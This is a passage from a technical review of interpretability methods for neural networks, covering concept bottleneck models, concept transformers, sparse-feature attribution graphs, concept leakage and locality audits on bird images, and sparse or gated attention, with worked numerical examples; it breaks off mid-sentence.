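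If f is linear, a concept's contribution is its weight times its score. Suppose a model gives "not good ." a score of 0.8 for praise and 0.9 for negation, and calculates the logit for "positive" as 2 × praise − 3 × negation. Praise contributes 1.6 and negation −2.7, for a total of −1.1. But if "not bad ." scores 0.1 for praise and 0.9 for negation, its logit is −2.5, lower than that of "not good ." even though it is the milder phrase. Fixed weights can't represent the way negation reverses a judgement. The designer has to add a concept such as "negated criticism" or use a more complicated f, which is harder to interpret.

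A short list of scores may also leave out information that the model needs. Concept embedding models therefore represent each concept by a vector. They calculate the concept's score from this vector, but f takes the vector itself as input. De Santis and colleagues note that this makes f hard to interpret, because the individual numbers in the vector have no clear meaning.

Their own model returns to a linear formula over the concept scores, but a neural network computes the weights for each text from the concepts' vectors, so negation could count against one review and in favour of another. In their text classification tests, the new models performed about as well as a network without concepts. Where no annotations existed, the researchers also used a language model to propose concepts, such as six signs of depression, and to score them. The formula gives each concept's exact contribution,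 but it doesn't explain why the network produced those weights.

Akash and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that a bottleneck model replaces the final part of the original classifier with a newly trained one. An auditor may therefore get a good explanation of the bottleneck model's predictions but learn little about the classifier already in use.

### Attention over concepts

Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, designed a final layer in which attention weights do have a simple relationship to the output. Each named concept has a learned vector, or concept token. The image patches supply the queries, and the concept tokens supply the keys and values. The layer averages the attention over patches and computes

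logit for class i = Σ_c γ_c β_ci

where γ_c is the average attention weight on concept c, and β_ci is what that concept would add to the logit for class i at a weight of 1. The layer's output goes straight to the logits, with no later layer to transform it, and β does not depend on the image. Each term in the sum is therefore a contribution by construction. An analyst still has to multiply the weight by β, which may be small or negative.

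Rigotti and colleagues prove that setting γ_c to zero must lower the probability of the class that concept c favours most. They call the scores faithful for this reason, but the guarantee is narrow because it doesn't cover how far the probability falls. Suppose there are only two classes, and "red breast" and "crest" each have a weight of 0.5. At that weight, "red breast" adds 0.5 to the logit for "cardinal" and "crest" adds 2, and neither affects the other class. Removing "crest" would then lower the probability of "cardinal" more than removing "red breast" would, even though their weights are equal.

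| Change | Logit for "cardinal" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| Set the weight on "red breast" to zero | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| Remove "red breast" and give its weight to "crest" | 4.0 | 0.982 |

The proof covers the second row, where the remaining weights no longer sum to 1. If the softmax redistributes the weight, the probability rises instead, just as the logit rose when the full stop was removed from "not good .". The paper also claims that a concept's score must be positively correlated with the probability of the class it favours. The proof covers only the case where one score rises and the others stay fixed, but raising the attention to one concept normally lowers it for the others.

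The proof also doesn't cover the other classes, whose scores may rise or fall when a concept's weight is set to zero. It doesn't show that "red breast" is the right name for the concept, or that the weight came from the patches containing the bird's breast, since earlier layers may already have mixed information between patches.

The results are still encouraging. When Rigotti and colleagues recoloured a cardinal from red to blue, attention moved from the concept "red forehead" to "blue forehead", and the model identified the bird as an indigo bunting. On 200 bird species, training with concept labels raised accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, to 88.0%, so the explanations did not reduce accuracy there.

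Two later designs change how the model relates concepts to the image. Hong, Park and Pavlic (2023), in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, argue that single patches can be unreliable predictors of high-level concepts, so they build each concept vector from features of the whole input. They keep the additive output and rely on the same proof, but β now varies with the image because the concept vectors do, so a concept could favour different classes in different images. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *ASCENT-ViT*, consider the original design fragile when an image changes slightly, and add features at several scales.

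### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A language model probably uses far more concepts than anyone could list in advance, although some models, such as Steerling-8B, have a concept layer. Single neurons are poor substitutes for concepts because many respond to several unrelated things. This may be because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons.

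Researchers train a second network to rewrite the model's internal vectors as sums of features. There are many features, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vectors themselves, while a transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. People then name a feature by studying the texts that activate it.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They used the features to draw attribution graphs, which trace one prediction from the input tokens through the active features to the output. An edge between two features has the value

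activation of the source × weight of the connection

and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. In a smaller model that completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features that promote the right letter in the right place.

This addition works only if the connections between features are linear, and attention is not linear, because its weights depend on the input. Ameisen and colleagues solved this by holding the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt. The graphs therefore show what information moved between positions but not why the heads moved it. They suspect that "National" seemed to have little influence in the acronym graph because it acted mainly by changing the attention weights.

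For some prompts, the omission makes a graph almost useless. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model came to attend to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

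### Why a head attended where it did

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting the attention score instead of the weight. Queries and keys are linear functions of the hidden states, so if the hidden states are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

term = activation of the query feature × activation of the key feature × interaction

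The interaction is a fixed number that depends on the two features and the head's learned matrices. Suppose that in "not good .", the full stop's position has query features with activations of 2 and 1, and key features with activations of 1 and 3.

| Query feature | Key feature | Interaction | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2) | First (1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| First (2) | Second (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Second (1) | First (1) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
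| Second (1) | Second (3) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| **Score** | | | **2.0** |

The full stop had this score in the three-token head. Removing the second key feature would lower the score to 0.8 and the full stop's attention weight from 0.665 to 0.374. In a real head, the sum also includes terms for a constant part of each hidden state and for the features' reconstruction error. With about a hundred active features per position, as in the transcoders, a single score has about 10,000 pairs of features, although an analyst can start with the largest contributions.

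The full stop's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. If "not" had a score of 4 instead of 0, the full stop's weight would be only 0.114, even though all four terms in its own score would be unchanged. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this dependence. An analyst can inspect the terms for every position, but has to work out by hand which other positions are important.

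To find out which heads matter, they also split each edge among the heads that carry it. A head's share is its attention weight times the effect its output would have on the target feature.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads combined two rough rules, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model named a typical aunt instead of Sally. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and moving these features to a wrong option changed the model's choice.

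In another case, the model had to check "The color of a banana is yellow?" One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour given, but they found no clear evidence of this.

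*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns similar feature pairs into general rules, in which one feature followed somewhere later by another makes a particular output feature more or less likely. Kamath and colleagues explain individual prompts, and their examples come from a model several generations old. These examples are good evidence that the method can uncover a mechanism, but not that it usually will.

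### Three ways a concept score can fail

A concept score requires a stronger claim than a token score, because it also depends on an interpretation of what a variable means. It can fail in three separate ways.

**The variable may not affect the output.** A model can represent a yellow beak without using that representation to produce its output. Deleting the variable or changing its strength tests whether it has an effect. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of switching off the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. That is fairly good for single steps, but the differences between the graphs and the real model grew considerably over several layers.

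**A concept's name may be wrong.** Ameisen and colleagues admit that their names for features are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. Elisha and colleagues test whether a concept's vector fits its name by measuring whether it points the same way as new examples of the concept. They use a separate score for influence, which measures whether the vector points the same way as the gradient for the class.

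Rigotti and colleagues trained concept transformers on a dataset of everyday objects, with and without a penalty for attending to the wrong concepts. The strongest penalty reduced the error in the concept scores from 0.246 to 0.060, while accuracy was 61.2% both times. The proof about setting a weight to zero applies to both models, so it guarantees the influence of the variables even in the model trained without the penalty, where their names mean very little.

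**The named concepts may not account for the whole prediction.** Attribution graphs use error nodes to represent whatever the features fail to reconstruct. In one representative graph, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence from tokens to output bypassed the error nodes. When a model refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the graph could not be used to trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Simplifying a graph for human readers leaves out more. Reducing one acronym graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the share it explained from 0.87 to 0.70.

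#### Leakage

A bottleneck model has no error nodes, since the label depends only on the concepts, but its concept scores can carry information other than whether the named concepts are present. This is called leakage. Suppose a model gives "yellow beak" a score of 0.95 for every blackbird and 0.85 for every toucan with a yellow beak. The scores correctly indicate that both kinds of bird have yellow beaks, but f can separate the species with a threshold of 0.9. If it does, it would be wrong to explain that the model chose "blackbird" because of the yellow beak.

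Such a model passes the usual checks. Its concept predictions are accurate, changing a concept score changes the label, and the concepts seem to explain the label completely. One way to look for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. If accuracy falls, the label depended on the exact values. Some of that dependence may be legitimate, because a score of 0.6 can reflect real uncertainty about a blurry beak. Researchers have measured leakage on bird images, where it is easier to check what a concept should depend on.

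Concept embedding models have more room for leakage because they represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. De Santis and colleagues' linear formula doesn't remove this leakage. Two texts with identical concept scores can still get different labels, because the network may use information in the vectors to choose different weights for each text.

### Features that change from one training run to the next

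Retraining the second network with different random starting values can produce a different set of features for the same model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this instability among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that split into several narrower ones.

This can happen even when the factorisation has no error. Suppose two images have hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the logit is the first number minus the second. Either of these pairs of concepts reconstructs both hidden states exactly, using no negative numbers.

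| Concept directions | Strengths for the first image | Contributions to its logit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 3 and −1 |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

The logit is 2 in both cases. With the directions in the first row, the image contains evidence for and against the class, but with those in the second row, it contains a single concept and no evidence against the class. Using more data and requiring sparse features usually narrows the choice, but more than one solution may still remain.

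This resembles the debate about whether different attention weights could give the same prediction. The best reply in that debate was that the model computed one particular set of weights, even if others might have worked. That reply doesn't apply to sparse features, because the model computed the hidden states but not the features, which come from a separate network trained afterwards.

A better defence is that an intervention tests a direction however it was found. If adding a "correct answer" feature to a wrong option makes the model choose that option, the direction affects the model's choice, even if another training run would have split it into three. This supports a claim about one feature's influence, but it doesn't justify treating the feature as one of the model's basic units or counting the concepts that contributed to a prediction.

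Another response is to restrict what the method can learn. When LAD's strengths are fixed in advance, for example, the best directions are normally unique. But a different list of concepts from the language model would still produce a different explanation. Analysts can also train several dictionaries and keep only the features that recur. This should remove accidental features, but it may also remove rare concepts that the model uses. A feature can also recur simply because every run used the same training method.

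## Whether a concept score depends on the part of the input it names

A score called "yellow beak" can be right about nearly every photograph without depending on the beak. If every yellow-beaked bird in the training data also has black plumage, the plumage predicts the concept just as well. A score based on the plumage then passes tests of its accuracy and its influence, even though it is named after the beak.

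What this score lacks is locality, the property that a concept's score depends only on the part of the input where the concept appears. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define the local region L(x) of a concept as a smallest set of features in input x that fully predicts the concept. If g(x) is the concept's score, locality means that

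g(x′) = g(x) whenever x′ and x are the same inside L(x)

If a concept concerns the whole picture, its region is the whole picture and the condition holds trivially. The condition also holds for a score that never changes, so a useful score must change with its region as well as stay the same when the rest of the picture changes.

If all birds of a species have the same tail colour, a patch of the head that identifies the species also fully predicts the tail colour. The definition therefore makes sense only if the region is where a person would see the concept. Raman and colleagues apply it that way, using marked body parts or boxes around objects.

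They argue that concept explanations depend on locality, meaning that a concept's score should depend on the part of the input the concept names. Suppose a model labels a picture "apple" and gives "red fruit" a high score, but the score depends on the fruit bowl. The explanation is then wrong even if the picture contains a red fruit. Leakage is a different fault, which concerns what the score reveals about the label.

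### Changing the rest of the picture

Raman and colleagues tested locality in three ways. In the harshest test, an optimiser altered the pixels outside a concept's region to change that concept's score as much as possible. The pictures contained triangles and squares at fixed places, and the shape in one place gave no clue to the shape in another. The networks predicted every concept perfectly, and using pixels outside a concept's region could not have helped them do so. Even so, the optimiser changed the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

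Deeper convolutional networks did worse even when their receptive fields were the same size. But optimised noise can mislead most image networks, so this test shows what could influence a score but is weaker evidence of what does in ordinary photographs.

A gentler test compared each picture with real pictures that had the same value for the concept, and recorded the largest difference in score. Training on more combinations of concepts reduced the difference. With half of the available combinations, the difference was 0.06 for the artificial shapes and 0.14 for photographs of birds and everyday objects. The comparison is imperfect because the pictures also differ inside the region, and it may be correct, for example, to score a blurred beak lower than a sharp one.

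In a more direct test, the researchers covered either the part of the picture that the concept names or a part that belongs to an unrelated concept. In a standard concept bottleneck model for birds, the concept's score changed by an average of 0.113 when the named part was covered and 0.107 when the unrelated part was covered. For everyday objects, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. Covering a bird's tail often did not change the predicted tail colour.

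Concept embedding models seemed more robust in the test with optimised noise, which is partly why Raman and colleagues recommend them. On the bird photographs, however, the models' scores changed by 0.035 when the right part disappeared and by 0.034 when the wrong part did, so they were steadier but no more dependent on the right part.

The training data help to explain why. Suppose each of s clues from other concepts predicts a red tail with an error of at most α, and each clue appears in at least a share β of pictures. Raman and colleagues give a bound for a predictor that uses only those clues:

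error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the error is below 5%, even though the predictor uses no input from the tail. The last term is valid only if the clues occur independently. Ten clues that always appear together are no better than one, and birds' features often appear together. The bound is therefore too low for many real datasets, but when concepts are correlated, training still does little to favor a local score.

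### When context is legitimate evidence

A birdwatcher who sees only a cardinal's head can be fairly confident that its tail is red, and it seems odd to call a model faulty for making the same inference. Raman and colleagues recognise that the tail is hidden in some photographs, where a model can predict its colour only from something else, such as the chest.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Context is good evidence for "this bird has a red tail", but not for "a red tail is visible in this photograph". Users of a bottleneck model usually need the second meaning, because the model is designed so that they can check the scores against the picture and correct them.

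*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a correction goes wrong. The part of the model that predicts the label learns what each score means from the scores themselves. Suppose the "red tail" score is 0.9 because the bird has a cardinal's head. A person notices that the bird has lost its red tail feathers and changes the score to 0. During training, a score near 0 went with birds whose heads did not look like a cardinal's, so the model treats the correction as evidence about the head, which the person never questioned.

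This reply still allows some use of context. A designer could give the model one score for what is visible and another for what is likely, and label each accurately. Saralajew and colleagues also accept Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. They object to crediting the named concepts with accuracy that came from elsewhere. They did not test corrections by people, so how much practical harm this causes is still unknown.

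### How much the bird concepts can explain

Saralajew and colleagues examined models trained on CUB, the standard dataset for concept bottleneck models. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one paid annotator recorded which of 312 attributes were present and how certain they were of each judgement.

Most research uses a simplified version with 112 concepts. In that version, a majority vote decides which concepts a species has, and every photograph of the species gets the same labels. A cardinal photographed from the front has a label for its tail even if the tail is out of sight. A model that recognises the species can therefore get all 112 concepts right from the species alone.

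The species-level labels agree with the original annotations for about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to the annotators' most certain judgements raises this only to 84%. Yet standard models reach a concept accuracy of almost 95% on the species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such models must be predicting what is typical of a species rather than what is visible. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, so a perfect observer might do better than 82%, but mistakes alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between 82% and 95%.

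Classifiers trained on the true per-image annotations, without the pictures, give an estimate of how well the concepts alone can identify a species. The best one identified 37.5% of test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 0.5%. Published bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The 37.5% is a reference point, and a model that sees the picture might legitimately exceed it, because the annotations are noisy and yes-or-no labels leave out details such as how curved a beak is.

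Some of the additional accuracy doesn't come from the concept scores. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's finished scores and compared its accuracy with the model's own. Concept embedding models with species-level labels identified the species correctly 76.9% of the time, and the classifier did so 69.7% of the time. With per-image labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. A linear classifier trained on the concept vectors instead of the scores reached 68.6%, so the missing information was in the vectors, and a user who inspects only the scores can't see it.

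### Shrinking the receptive field

A bypass can't explain accuracy that comes from the concept scores. To find out how information about the species gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues varied the receptive field of the network that produces them.

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors. ResNet50 has a receptive field that covers most or all of the picture. In BagNet networks, each vector depends on a square patch of fixed size and on nothing outside it.
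2. Each concept has its own small set of layers, which converts every vector in the grid into a vector for that concept.
3. The model compares these vectors with a learned concept vector by cosine similarity, and the best match anywhere in the grid becomes the concept's score.
4. After training on the concept labels alone, the researchers freeze the scores and train a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

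Because the classifier receives only the scores, its accuracy measures how much information the scores contain about the species. The pictures are 224 × 224 pixels, so a 33 × 33 patch covers about 2% of a picture. The results below are for species-level labels.

| Receptive field | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
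| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Going from the whole picture to patches of 33 pixels lowers species accuracy by 29 percentage points, but concept accuracy by only 5.4 points. Much of the species information in the larger network's scores therefore seems to come from beyond a small patch. The network can combine the head, the outline and perhaps the background, and all 112 scores can contain some information from that combination.

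Some of the 29 points are legitimate, because the concepts include the bird's size and overall shape, which can't be judged from a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues make the same point about patterns and about colours that extend over several parts. The results for the smallest patches probably reflect this missing information more than any greater reliance on the part each concept names. At 9 pixels, the scores identify fewer species than the true annotations do, and they also predict the concepts less well.

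With patches of 33 pixels, training on the species and the concepts at the same time raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. A model with higher species accuracy can therefore give worse explanations, because its concept scores match the named concepts less well.

The model also needed separate layers for each concept. When all concepts shared one set, concept accuracy with 33-pixel patches fell to 77.2% and species accuracy to 21%. Cosine similarity is a likely reason, because two concepts in the same patch, such as a wing's colour and its pattern, can't both match one shared vector well unless their concept vectors are nearly the same.

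The researchers used cosine similarity because ordinary scores also depend on the length of the feature vector. In a standard bottleneck model, a long vector tended to push many concept scores to their extremes at once, and differences in length explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Removing the effect of length from such a model lowered its species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, so length carried a good deal of information about the species that had little to do with any one concept.

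### Small patches in the wrong place

The scores of the model with 33-pixel patches may not contain the same information as the true annotations, even though its species accuracy of 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support. A small receptive field limits how much of the picture a score can draw on but doesn't determine which part, so it doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the part it names.

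Since each score comes from one patch, the researchers could check where that patch was. They counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of its best patch was within about 34 pixels of the marked body part. They checked only visible parts and concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present.

| Body part | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
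| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict the labels for the body, wings and tail. The head is often the best clue to a bird's species, and the species determines every label, so a patch of the head predicts "red tail" more reliably than the tail does, especially when the tail is out of sight. The closeness of 43% to 37.5% must be partly a coincidence, since many of the scores named for other parts also contain information about heads.

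Labeling each photograph separately weakens this shortcut but does not remove it. The head no longer reveals whether the annotator could see the tail. A stricter test checked whether a patch was closer to its own part than to another part with the same kind of attribute. The result was 0.57 with per-image labels and 0.52 with species-level labels, where chance is 0.50. Per-image training also hurt species classification, which reached only 25% accuracy from the scores.

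Saralajew and colleagues then blurred body parts and measured how far the scores fell. They compared the 33-pixel-patch model with a concept embedding model, both trained on species-level labels. The patch model's scores range from −1 to 1 and the embedding model's from 0 to 1, and the two models received differently prepared pictures, so scores should only be compared within a column. The values in the rows for unrelated parts and random areas were calculated from the differences the researchers report.

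| What they blurred | Fall in score, 33-pixel patches | Fall in score, concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's own part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

In the model with small patches, blurring the part a concept names had more than five times the effect of blurring a random area. But blurring an unrelated part had about two thirds of the effect of blurring the named part, as one would expect if many concept scores depend on the head. Blurring the head lowered scores by 0.755 on average, compared with 0.135 for other parts.

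The concept embedding model's scores changed by nearly the same small amount whether the concept's own part or an unrelated one was blurred. They may have changed so little partly because they were close to 1, where even a large change in the underlying evidence has a small effect on a probability. Whatever the cause, the scores would hardly help a reader understand why blurring the concept's own part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

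These results come from one dataset with noisy labels, and all the networks were convolutional. ResNet50 and the BagNet networks also differ in more than their receptive fields. The researchers didn't try every combination of settings; for example, they combined species training with 33-pixel patches but not with the larger receptive field. The sweep is good evidence that context outside a patch is a major source of information about the species, but the 29 points don't precisely measure its share.

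The masking results from Raman and colleagues suggest the same thing. Saralajew and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, in which most concepts in standard bottleneck models failed a similar location test with eight different networks. These studies also relied on CUB, so they are stronger evidence about bird concepts than about concepts in general.

### Why vision transformers are harder to check

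A full-attention transformer can use the whole image from its first layer, so its receptive field can't be limited to 33 pixels without restricting the attention. A patch's position also doesn't show where its information came from. If a BagNet model bases its tail score on the head, its map shows this by highlighting the head. In a transformer, attention may already have copied information about the head to the tail's position, so the map could highlight the tail even though the evidence came from the head.

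Elisha and colleagues' concept heatmaps do not extend to vision transformers for this reason, and the team calls localised concept explanations for these models an open challenge. They still use patch positions to build concept vectors for transformers, by averaging the hidden states from an intermediate layer whose patches overlap the concept. An average over many pictures can still give a useful direction when individual positions are somewhat mixed, whereas a heatmap of one photograph needs each position to be right.

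A second obstacle is that a standard vision transformer classifies from the classification token alone, as Patrício, Teixeira and Neves note in *ViConEx-Med* (2025). It does not use the patches' hidden states output by the last layer, so a concept map made from those states would describe vectors that have no effect on the prediction.

This matters for the named concepts of Akash and colleagues, whose method rebuilds the vector at each location as a sum of concept directions. Their argument that this preserves the prediction relies on the network averaging all locations before a linear classifier, so that small errors at the locations cause only small errors in the average and the logits. The argument doesn't apply to a model that classifies from a separate token, because rebuilding the patches accurately doesn't ensure that the token, or the prediction, stays the same. Their main tests use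 convolutional networks. They also include a case study of a vision transformer, but the argument covers such a model only if it averages its patches too.

A transformer that averages its patches would restore the direct link from patches to output, but it could make the location problem worse. Raghu and colleagues found that patches in such models kept less information about their original location than patches in models with a classification token. A designer may therefore have to choose between a map whose entries add up to the output and a map whose positions correspond to the same positions in the image.

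### Training scores to use the right region

One response is to add a penalty when a concept score depends on the wrong part of the input. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this without human concept labels. A language model proposes concepts such as "black beak", and CLIP estimates which image patches match each one. The bottleneck model uses these estimates to learn a typical feature vector, called a prototype, for each concept.

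The locality loss is then the divergence between two maps for each concept. One shows how similar each location is to the concept's prototype. The other estimates each location's influence on the concept's score by multiplying the features there by the score's average gradient. Reducing this divergence during training makes each score depend more on locations that resemble its concept.

Jeon and colleagues checked whether the resulting heatmaps included the marked body part or skin lesion. They also deleted the region around it from the picture and measured how much of the concept's score remained. The baseline in the table is an earlier model that also needs no human concept labels.

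| Dataset | Heatmap includes the part, baseline | With locality loss | Score left after deletion, baseline | With locality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 65% | 72% | 87% | 79% |
| ImageNet animals | 57% | 82% | 94% | 88% |
| Skin diseases | 87% | 85% | 81% | 66% |

The heatmaps improved a great deal for animals, but deleting the named part of an animal still left 88% of the concept score. The heatmap test probably overstates the improvement because it uses Grad-CAM, which combines features and gradients in much the same way as the influence map in the training loss. The test therefore partly checks whether training achieved its own objective. The deletion test is more independent, and it shows a real but modest gain. Accuracy on birds was 75.2%, compared with 73.2% for the baseline and 76.5% for the most accurate alternative.

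The main results are for convolutional networks. The loss needs only a grid of vectors, so someone could apply it to a transformer's patches. But it would align the score with positions in the grid, not with pixels. If the vector at the beak's position already held information from the rest of the bird, a score could satisfy the loss perfectly and still depend on the whole image. The large share of the score that remains after deletion suggests that this may already happen in convolutional networks with wide receptive fields.

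Patrício and colleagues use a transformer and give each concept its own token. Their model predicts concepts in medical images, such as the colours in a skin lesion, but does not make a diagnosis. In the early layers, patches exchange information only with one another. In the last layers, each concept token takes in information from the patches, and its attention weights show which patches it came from. An extra loss pushes the concept tokens apart so that they don't all attend to the same area. Training requires only a list of the concepts present in each image, not outlines of where they appear.

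They compared the resulting maps with outlines of the concepts using the Dice score, which is 100% for perfect overlap and 0 for none. The full version of the model scored 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier method on five of six datasets, and 0.6 points lower on the sixth. Its scores ranged from 40% for retinal damage to 79% for structures in skin lesions. One of the datasets had only 21 test images. On average across the six datasets, the brightest point of the map fell inside the correct region 53% of the time, compared with 32% for a strong earlier transformer. The new model's F1 score for predicting the concepts was never more than 3.4 points below that of an ordinary vision transformer.

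Even if a concept's attention map covers the right region, the concept score may not depend on that region. Earlier layers mix information between patches, so attention to a dark spot may collect information from elsewhere in the lesion. Patrício and colleagues multiply the maps by a second map made from the patches, then smooth them using the attention between patches. These steps can improve the overlap with an outline without changing what the concept score depends on. The final score also averages predictions from the visual concept tokens, the patches and a set of text-based tokens.

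A method can produce better maps than others and still give inaccurate concept scores. In their comparison, the earlier method with the best overlap on the retinal images, at 38%, was only 48% accurate at predicting which kinds of damage were present.

When the researchers removed the highest-scoring areas, predictions got worse faster with the new maps than with the earlier transformer's maps, which is some evidence that the new maps reflect what the model uses. To test locality, they would also have to remove areas that belong to other concepts and check whether the score stays the same.

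None of these studies repeats the controlled sweep of receptive fields on a vision transformer. The blurring test from the bird audit would be easier to repeat because it needs no map and works with any model that reports concept scores. It would require images with marked parts and a comparison between blurring the concept's own part and blurring an unrelated one.

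## Limiting what is mixed while keeping long-range links

The bird models with small patches kept distant evidence out of their concept scores only because it lay outside their receptive fields. A language model often needs distant evidence, because the name a pronoun refers to or the exception to a contract clause may be thousands of tokens away. Some designs therefore keep long-range links and limit something else, for example the number of links, the number of connections between neurons, or the routes from the last hidden state to the output. If such a design performs nearly as well and makes the model easier to interpret, a model can combine long-range modelling with explanation by concepts.

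### Fixed windows

The simplest restriction lets each position attend only to itself and the w − 1 positions before it. This limits what one layer can mix, but each layer passes on what the layers below have collected. After L layers, a hidden state can draw on this many positions:

reach = L × (w − 1) + 1

With a window of 512 positions, a 32-layer model has a reach of 16,353 positions, so all of a fairly long document can still affect the last hidden state.

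The window also makes long-range influence harder to trace. Information from 10,000 positions back must pass through at least 20 layers and 19 intermediate positions to reach the end of the text, and it can mix with other information at each one. With full attention, a head can collect it in one step. A heatmap of the windowed model never shows a link between the last position and the distant token, even if the prediction depends heavily on that token.

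The same thing happens in "not good ." with a window of two positions, two layers and equal attention to every position in the window. In the second layer, the last position gives half its attention to "good", half to itself and none to "not". Yet if we leave out residual connections, a quarter of its final hidden state comes from "not", by way of "good".

Some long-context models, such as Big Bird, add random links and a few global tokens to a local attention window. The global tokens exchange information with every position, so information can pass between any two positions in at most two layers. But a global token mixes information from many positions, so the attention weight on it doesn't show where a particular piece of information came from.

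In *Extend and Explain*, Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) trained Big Bird to predict patients' conditions from medical records of up to 32,768 tokens. Its average precision was more than 5 percentage points higher than a convolutional network's. But they found its attention weights hard to analyse, partly because not all tokens attend to each other, so they explained its predictions by masking parts of the text instead. Their method masks each block of 10 word pieces with a probability of 10%, runs the classifier and repeats this many times. A block's score is the average drop in the predicted probability when the block is masked minus the average drop when it is left in. Masking every block about 100 times takes about 1,000 runs, whatever the length of the document.

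For one prediction of atrial fibrillation, a high-scoring block mentioned amiodarone, a drug doctors mostly use for that condition. Two clinicians rated about 1.7 times as many blocks informative for this method as for an earlier one. Their ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

### Selecting a few positions for each query

A model's links can instead depend on the text. Top-k attention keeps only the k positions with the highest scores for each query, wherever they are in the text, so it can keep long-range links. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) classes DeepSeek's sparse attention as a top-k method.

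When a head selects which positions to attend to, any position it leaves out adds nothing to its output, whereas a position with a tiny weight may still contribute. But this guarantee covers only one layer. If each position selects k others per layer, a hidden state after L layers can hold information from up to kᴸ tokens. With k = 8, that is 32,768 tokens after five layers, and k is usually much larger in practice.

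Selection by score can also keep the wrong tokens. In the three-token head, k = 2 keeps the full stop and "good" but drops "not", and the output rises from 0.407 to 0.843. With k = 1, only the full stop remains and the output is 0.05. A model trained with top-k attention would learn scores suited to that selection, but the list of selected positions still doesn't show what information the head took from them or whether that information raised or lowered the output. The selection in efficient models of this kind therefore doesn't explain the output, although it leaves an analyst fewer positions to examine.

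Draye and colleagues object that imposing top-k attention on an already trained model ruins its performance, and that no single k works well. A small k removes necessary links, while a large one leaves too many to interpret. Every query also gets the same number of links, even when a head has nothing useful to attend to.

### Learning which links to keep

Their own method continues the training of an existing model and adds a gate to every link. The gate gᵢⱼ for the link from position j to position i is either 0 or 1:

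- chance that the gate is open: σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)
- head output at position i: Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and aᵢⱼ is the usual attention weight. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, but the gates depend on how high the scores are. If all the scores for a query are strongly negative, every gate closes and the head adds nothing. Ordinary heads need an attention sink to do this. In the gated version of GPT-2, attention to the beginning marker was about zero from the sixth layer onward, while in the original it stayed high.

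Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the model's prediction loss stays at or below a target. It does this by minimising

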